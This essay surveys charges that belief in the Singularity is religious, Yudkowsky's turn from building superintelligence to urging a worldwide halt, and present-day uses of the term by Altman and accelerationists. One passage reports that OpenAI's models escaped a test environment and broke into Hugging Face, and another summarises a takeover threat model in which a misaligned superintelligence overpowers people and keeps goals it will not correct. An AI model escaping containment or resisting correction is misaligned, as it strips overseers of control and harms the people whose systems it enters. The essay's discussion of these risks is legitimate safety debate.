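Horgan made the best-known version of the charge in June 2008, when the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum devoted an issue to the Singularity. He called it "a religious rather than a scientific vision" and "the rapture for nerds". The rapture is the event in which, some Christians believe, Jesus will take the faithful to heaven and leave everyone else behind. IEET's *Is The Singularity A Religious Doctrine?* discusses the first of these descriptions. Horgan thought engineers and scientists should be solving the world's problems instead of indulging in "escapist, pseudoscientific fantasies".

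The phrase comes from Ken MacLeod's novel *The Cassini Division* (1998). SF Encyclopedia attributes it to a character, and Los Angeles Review of Books' *The Rapture of the Nerds by Charles Stross and Cory Doctorow* calls it "clearly dismissive and ironic". In the novel, though, the superhuman machines are real. Glenn (2020), in *Diamond Age 75 (53)*, describes a military force that guards humanity against them and plans to attack first. MacLeod's joke is about the people who look forward to such machines, so it doesn't depend on whether the machines are possible.

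Horgan's argument rested partly on the fact that nobody had deciphered the neural code, but much of it was about motives. In Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick*, he called a 2008 conference, where he had debated Kurzweil, "a revival meeting for the faithful". He also wondered whether Kurzweil still believed his own forecast or was just using it to sell books, lectures and food supplements. Kurzweil's motives don't affect whether the forecast is right.

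The skeptic Michael Shermer is also suspicious of the dates. In Scientific American's *In the Year 9595*, he writes that he becomes wary when a prophet expects the biggest event in human history within the prophet's own lifetime, and that he would like to hear someone predict it for the year 7510. Kurzweil, who hopes to live until 2045, fits this pattern, but AI forecasters in general do not seem to. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala studied 95 dated predictions of human-level AI and found no tendency to place it just before the forecaster's likely death. More than a third of the predictions put it 15 to 25 years ahead, which suggests a different bias, toward dates close enough to be exciting but too far away to check soon.

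### Geraci's comparison with apocalyptic religion

Geraci (2010), in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, makes the comparison with religion in more detail. Geraci, a scholar of religion, uses "Apocalyptic AI" for the belief that machines will soon become transcendently intelligent and that people will live forever by uploading their minds. He finds it mainly in popular books by Kurzweil and Moravec, and compares it with ancient Jewish and Christian texts such as the Book of Revelation. The last column of this table adds Yudkowsky's *Principles*:

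| Question | Ancient apocalyptic texts | Kurzweil and Moravec, as Geraci reads them | Yudkowsky's *Principles* |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is wrong with the world? | Evil forces make good people suffer | Bodies limit what minds can learn, and then die | People suffer and die, and a superweapon may kill everyone |
| What brings the change? | God | Evolution, continued by technology | People who work for it |
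| Is it certain? | Yes, it is God's plan | Yes, progress is inevitable | No |
| What comes afterward? | Angelic bodies in a kingdom without evil | Immortal minds in virtual worlds, with copies of the dead | Perhaps endless growth for everyone, perhaps extinction |

The resemblance to a faith is close for Kurzweil and Moravec but weaker for the early Singularitarians, who thought the Singularity might never happen and might kill them if it did.

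Geraci argues that belief in Apocalyptic AI results from the West's religious heritage, and he uses Japan as a comparison. In Shinto, natural and manufactured objects can have sacred power, and Japanese factories often held Shinto rituals when they installed their first robots. The roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the Buddha-nature within them. These examples suggest that religion affects what people expect from machines, but they do not show that the wish to live forever comes from Jewish and Christian apocalypses, since the first emperor of China sent expeditions to find an elixir of immortality more than 2,200 years ago. Hughes, in *The Politics of Transhumanism and the Techno-millennial Imagination, 1626–2030*, accepts that transhumanism has religious ancestors but calls its aspirations "ancient and transcultural".

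Geraci also borrows the term "authentic fake" from the historian of religions David Chidester. It means a fraudulent set of practices that still serves real religious functions, such as giving people a community and a purpose. "Fraudulent" is a harsh word for sincere people, but the *Principles* did serve such functions for Yudkowsky, who wrote them. He wrote that he could look any starving beggar or cancer patient in the eye, because he was working to end all such suffering permanently. He wished that unhappy people everywhere could know there was still hope.

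Geraci says these beliefs matter "whether or not they are plausible", because they influence public debate and funding. In his survey, 30 percent of robotics enthusiasts had read at least one of the books. But many people at Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute, where Moravec had worked, told him they had never discussed the claims before. He concludes that most robotics research does not depend on these claims.

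Kurzweil acknowledges the resemblance to religion. In "The Singularity as Transcendence", part of his 2005 book, he writes that evolution moves toward greater knowledge, intelligence, beauty and love, qualities that monotheists attribute to God without limit. He concludes that evolution comes ever closer to this idea of God but never reaches it, and he therefore considers freeing human thought from biology a spiritual undertaking. He also recounts telling Bill Gates that people need a new religion, since a main role of the old ones was to make sense of death when people could do little about it. But he denies that he was looking for a substitute faith and says he began studying technological trends to time his inventions well.

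### Bringsjord's claim that believers rely on faith

Bringsjord and Bringsjord (2011), in *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic*, ask what could justify believing in something very important that nobody has yet seen. They recognize three possible grounds:

- **Rationalism:** a proof, or at least a deductive argument from evident premises.
- **Empiricism:** direct perception of the thing or event.
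- **Fideism:** faith, without evidence or even against it.

They then argue as follows:

1. The abstract arguments that the Singularity will come within about a century all fail.
2. Nobody has perceived it, and what people can perceive counts against it. For example, a bright toddler "makes a mockery" of any machine that tries to use language.
3. People who believe in the Singularity are therefore fideists, and science and engineering should not take their belief seriously.

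The list of grounds leaves out most ordinary reasoning about the future. A doctor who expects a patient to recover can't yet prove or observe the recovery, but has evidence from similar patients. Vinge wrote in a published reply that pure rationalism is of little use outside mathematics, and that people who plan for future technology have to consider several scenarios and watch for signs of each.

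In a longer 2012 version, Bringsjord and his colleagues objected that nobody can be certain human-level AI will ever exist, because human minds might be more powerful than any Turing machine. Michael Anissimov replied that cognitive science gives little reason to think so. Uncertain premises can also support a probable conclusion. If an argument needs three independent premises and each is 80 percent likely, the chance that all three are true is about 51 percent. The charge of fideism is fair against someone who is certain of the Singularity or its date, but not against someone who thinks it slightly more likely than not because of an argument like this.

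The comparison with a toddler is out of date, because programs can now hold long conversations and write essays, which no toddler can do. If the toddler's advantage was evidence against the Singularity in 2011, the loss of that advantage should count somewhat in favor.

### TESCREAL

In 2023 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven movements that they consider a single bundle:

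- transhumanism;
- Extropianism;
- singularitarianism;
- modern cosmism, which hopes to spread intelligence through the universe;
- rationalism, meaning the community that grew up around Yudkowsky's writings on clear thinking;
- effective altruism, which tries to do as much good as possible with limited money and time;
- longtermism, which gives great weight to the effects of our actions on the far future.

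In an April 2024 paper in the journal First Monday, Gebru and Torres argue that these movements share leading figures and descend from twentieth-century eugenics. They say members use promises of utopia and warnings of extinction to justify building unsafe AI, while drawing attention away from present harms such as biased algorithms and environmental damage.

The Singularitarians do have historical connections to the Extropians and the rationalists. An Extropian coined their name, Yudkowsky first looked for supporters among the Extropians, and he later founded LessWrong, the rationalists' main forum. The link to eugenics is mostly through transhumanism. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularized the word "transhumanism" in 1957, became president of Britain's Eugenics Society two years later. But these connections do not show what later members believed, and the Singularitarian principle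 of Globalism excludes anyone who wants superintelligence only for themselves or a chosen few.

In Asterisk, a magazine with ties to effective altruism, Ozy Brennan objects that Gebru and Torres treat very different philosophies as one movement and take thought experiments out of context. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, says he has never met a cosmist. James Hughes and Eli Sennesh call TESCREAL a left-wing conspiracy theory that joins groups with incompatible beliefs. The philosopher Seth Lazar finds it "highly polemical"; Torres replied that this is in the eye of the beholder.

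The TESCREAL bundle includes people who want AI research to go as fast as possible and people who want to stop it. Gebru and Torres argue that both sides exaggerate the importance of hypothetical future AI. Even if they are right, a legislator cannot tell from the label "TESCREAList" which policy a person supports.

### Motives and truth

Yudkowsky tried to keep religion out of the movement from the start. The *Principles* require the Singularity to be a natural event, and he asked anyone with a religious purpose to mention it at most once. He wrote that the principles were "surely not articles of faith". He admitted he might be a fanatic but promised not to be a stupid one. These rules govern how Singularitarians work and argue, but a person can still pursue a natural event out of longings much like religious ones.

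In his 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky complained about a fourth meaning of "Singularity", which he called "Apocalyptism". People understood the word this way after reading a blog post about a newspaper article and concluding that some nerds were expecting an unspecified "huge nerd thing". They dismissed the idea as "geek religion" without encountering any of the three schools' claims. Yudkowsky wrote that a school of thought needs an argument as well as a definition.

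Yudkowsky gave Horgan his fullest answer in a 2016 Scientific American interview. When Horgan asked why it was wrong to call the Singularity an escapist fantasy, Yudkowsky replied, "Because you're trying to forecast empirical facts by psychoanalyzing people." He argued that whether a self-improving AI would keep finding improvements depends on facts about algorithms. Some people will be escapist whatever those facts are, so their existence is very weak evidence either way.

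A forecaster's motives matter when you rely on their word. Suppose you give an intelligence explosion a 10 percent chance, and then a forecaster predicts one. A careful forecaster might make that prediction 80 percent of the time if an explosion were coming and 20 percent of the time if it were not, so hearing it should raise your estimate to about 31 percent. A wishful forecaster might make it 95 percent of the time if an explosion were coming and 90 percent of the time if it were not, which should raise your estimate only to about 10.5 percent.

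Learning that a forecaster is thinking wishfully is therefore a good reason to ignore the prediction, but not to lower your estimate below the original 10 percent. The charge that belief in the Singularity is religious should trouble people who believe in it because Kurzweil does, but it doesn't weaken an argument they can check for themselves, such as Good's.

Horgan also objected that the Singularity distracts people from urgent problems. Yudkowsky agreed that this was possible. If there is no intelligence explosion, or if AI is easy to control, the money spent on his research could have bought mosquito nets to prevent malaria. If AI is dangerous and nobody prepares, the children those nets saved will die anyway. Whether the Singularity is a distraction therefore depends on which case is more likely.

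In *The Singularity Cult*, Horgan (2025) stands by his 2008 statement but no longer finds the subject funny. ChatGPT surprised him, and some of the world's richest men now hold a version of the belief and have political influence. He cites a clip of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that climate change will not be very hard to solve with a powerful superintelligence. Horgan answers that data centers are making climate change worse now. This criticism is stronger than the charge that the belief is a religion, because people can measure the pollution.

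### How Yudkowsky changed his mind

In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky wrote of the future he described: "I intend to spend my life making it real." His early reasons for not worrying much about an AI's goals amounted to this argument:

1. If some things really are morally right, a superintelligence will discover what they are and do them.
2. If nothing is really right or wrong, a future in which AI kills everyone is no worse than any other.
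3. It therefore makes sense to build a superintelligence in either case.

The first premise is wrong because knowing what is right is not the same as wanting to do it. Two equally intelligent machines could be identical except that one has an extra part that reverses its goals. They would reason equally well and do opposite things. The second premise is also doubtful, because people can care whether their children live without first settling whether morality is objective.

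Yudkowsky began to have these doubts within about eight months of co-founding the Singularity Institute in July 2000. In 2001 he published a long technical report on the problem, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, which described the design features a benevolent AI would need and analyzed how its psychology might differ from a human's. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) revised the goal itself, proposing that an AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. Yudkowsky joked that the text should stay current until late June, when he planned to have an unexpected insight, but the insight came within two days.

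On his website, Yudkowsky calls everything he wrote in or before 2002, including the *Principles*, "completely obsolete". He also explains there that the first AI's goals matter so much because an AI that can rewrite itself will tend to keep the goals it already has. Similarly, Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he does not want people to die. If the AI's first goals are wrong, it will have no reason to correct them, so a project that hurries may make a permanent mistake.

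In the 2016 interview, he did not yet favor a ban. He said that good outcomes would take hard work, but he doubted that any law he could "reasonably decree" would delay AI for very long. He preferred a well-paid research project on an island, where scientists could collaborate without publishing results that would speed up everyone else. In a March 2023 article in Time magazine, he called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs.

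Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, set out the case for stopping in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Engineers train AI systems instead of designing them part by part, and do not understand what results.
2. Training a system to behave well does not reliably give it the goals that its trainers intended.
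3. A superintelligence with other goals would use the resources people need to live, and people could not stop it.
4. There would be no second attempt, because methods that work on weaker systems may fail on the first one that can overpower humanity.
5. Governments should therefore stop anyone from building superintelligence.

The second and fourth steps are the most disputed. Many researchers expect training methods to improve along with the systems, and some expect AI to advance gradually enough for people to notice and correct mistakes. The fourth step is hard to test safely because the first real test would itself be dangerous.

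In 2000 Yudkowsky argued that bans only drive research into secret projects. He and Soares now propose a treaty under which inspectors would monitor any group of more than about eight of the best AI chips of 2024. Large data centers are hard to hide, and only a few companies can make the chips. But better algorithms would weaken the limit. Suppose training a dangerous system takes 10,000 chips today. If algorithms become six times as efficient each year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, the same training would take about eight chips after four years (10,000/6⁴ ≈ 8). Yudkowsky and Soares therefore also want to ban publishing research on more efficient methods. This ban would be much harder to enforce than a limit on chips, because researchers can share an idea in a short message.

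### Which principles he dropped

| Principle of 2000 | Yudkowsky's position by 2025 |
|---|---|
| Singularity | He has stopped using the word but still expects superintelligence to change everything |
| Activism | He is still an activist, but now campaigns against building superintelligence with current methods |
| Ultratechnology | Kept |
| Globalism | Kept, since he expects everyone to share the same fate |
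| Apotheosis | Still a hope, but only if people first learn how to build AI safely |
| Solidarity | He has dropped its call for haste |
| Intelligence | He still values it but no longer expects it to bring benevolence |
| Independence | Individuals can still act alone, but his plan needs governments to cooperate |
| Nonsuppression | Reversed |

He had doubts about Nonsuppression from the beginning. He first suggested it in September 1999, in a mailing-list message titled *Principle of Nonsuppression*, after someone had proposed monitoring AI research and curbing it if necessary. He wrote that he was "not sure", but "maybe" it should be a Singularitarian principle. He added that if a rival group succeeded in regulating AI, he might have to push for regulation of nanotechnology. The principle was partly a truce between people who feared different technologies, and it made less sense once he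 came to fear his own technology, AI.

Whether Yudkowsky is still a Singularitarian under his own definition depends on which kind of greater-than-human intelligence counts. He opposes creating it with AI for now, but he and Soares favor research on making people more intelligent, in the hope that such people could solve AI safety. Under the *Principles*, someone who advocates only one kind of Singularity can still be a Singularitarian, and biological improvement was one of Vinge's four routes to greater-than-human intelligence.

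### The institute, the Summit and the university

Kurzweil, Yudkowsky and the investor Peter Thiel started the Singularity Summit at Stanford University in 2006, and the institute held it every year until 2012. The speakers included skeptics such as Horgan, Hofstadter and Shermer, so "revival meeting" is a somewhat unfair description. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg spoke in 2010, the year they co-founded DeepMind, one of the leading AI companies. Although the people who ran the summit worried about AI safety, it helped DeepMind get funding from Thiel, who became one of the company's early investors.

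Singularity University taught people to anticipate new technologies and use them against problems such as disease, but not to build a superintelligence. Kurzweil and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis founded it at NASA's Ames Research Park in California, with money from Google and others. It offered a nine-week graduate program and ten-day courses for executives, and used Kurzweil's books as textbooks. According to Geraci, more than 1,200 people applied for the 40 places in its first graduate program. The school was never an accredited university, and it later became a for-profit company.

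The university bought the Summit in late 2012, and the Singularity Institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in January 2013. The word "Singularity" thus passed to an organization closer to Kurzweil's views. The institute's new name appears on *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), in which Hanson and Yudkowsky republished their 2008 blog debate. The institute, which began with a plan to build superintelligence, kept working on the theory of safe AI, but in 2024 it made public communication and policy its priorities. It now campaigns for a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence.

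### Who uses the words now

The British futurist David Wood is one of the few people who still call themselves singularitarians. Transpolitica's *The Singularity Principles*, the preface to his book, defines the Singularity as the emergence of human-level AI and the transformation of human life that follows. It describes a stance that such AI could arrive within a few decades, would be very hard to control, and might be catastrophic or wonderful. Wood considers the date too uncertain to rule out any year. He gives the example of the physicist Lord Kelvin, who said in 1902 that no aeroplane would ever be a practical success, a year before the Wright brothers flew.

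Wood probably qualifies as a Singularitarian in Yudkowsky's sense because he campaigns for a good Singularity; holding these views would not be enough. He differs from the Singularitarians of 2000 mainly over Nonsuppression. Transpolitica's *The principles in depth* includes methods to ensure that developers act responsibly, along with a section on enforcement. Rejecting Nonsuppression does not exclude him, though, because it was one of the descriptive principles.

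Altman often uses the word "singularity" but changes its date. His June 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity" said that humanity was already past the event horizon and that the takeoff had started. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) reports that he said in July 2026, "We're now, like, in the singularity." A few days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into another company, Hugging Face. Sanders (2026), in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, reports that Altman said in December that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity".

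Altman must mean different things by "singularity", since an event cannot be under way in July and still to come in December. The two articles also define it differently. ABC News describes a threshold at which AI can improve itself, while Sanders describes progress so rapid that it escapes human control and understanding. AI could reach the first point years before the second, or never reach the second at all.

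The 2000 definition fits Altman well, although he does not call himself a Singularitarian. He thinks superhuman AI will be "hugely positive", says he has waited for this moment his whole life and runs a company that is trying to build it. Globalism also requires a Singularitarian to accept another group's success as his own. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that is close to building human-level AI first, and to help it instead, but nobody knows whether the company would keep that promise.

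In December Altman also asked for limits on how fast and how far recursive self-improvement may go. He said he was not very confident that nothing would go wrong for people without them, and that this was a hard conclusion for him as a "natural-born tech accelerationist". He does not expect the limits to last forever, because he thinks people will become more intelligent too. Such limits conflict with Nonsuppression if governments impose them on every developer, but they are compatible with the definition.

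People who want faster progress have kept the principles that Yudkowsky gave up. In 2022 some of them began to call themselves effective accelerationists. The investor Marc Andreessen, who shares many of their views, published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" in 2023. He argued that slowing AI leads to deaths that AI could have prevented, and that allowing these deaths is a form of murder. Yudkowsky had made a milder version of this argument in 2000, when he wrote that delay would condemn people to die of old age.

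Accelerationists who deliberately work toward greater-than-human intelligence are Singularitarians under the 2000 definition, whatever they call themselves. Those who mainly want economic growth may also qualify, since Yudkowsky accepted people who defined the Singularity by accelerating technology. An investor who backs AI companies only for profit does not qualify. Neither does Jeff Bezos, on the evidence Horgan gives for including him in the "Singularity cult". Horgan cites Bezos's wish for people to expand into space so that they never have to limit their numbers or energy use.
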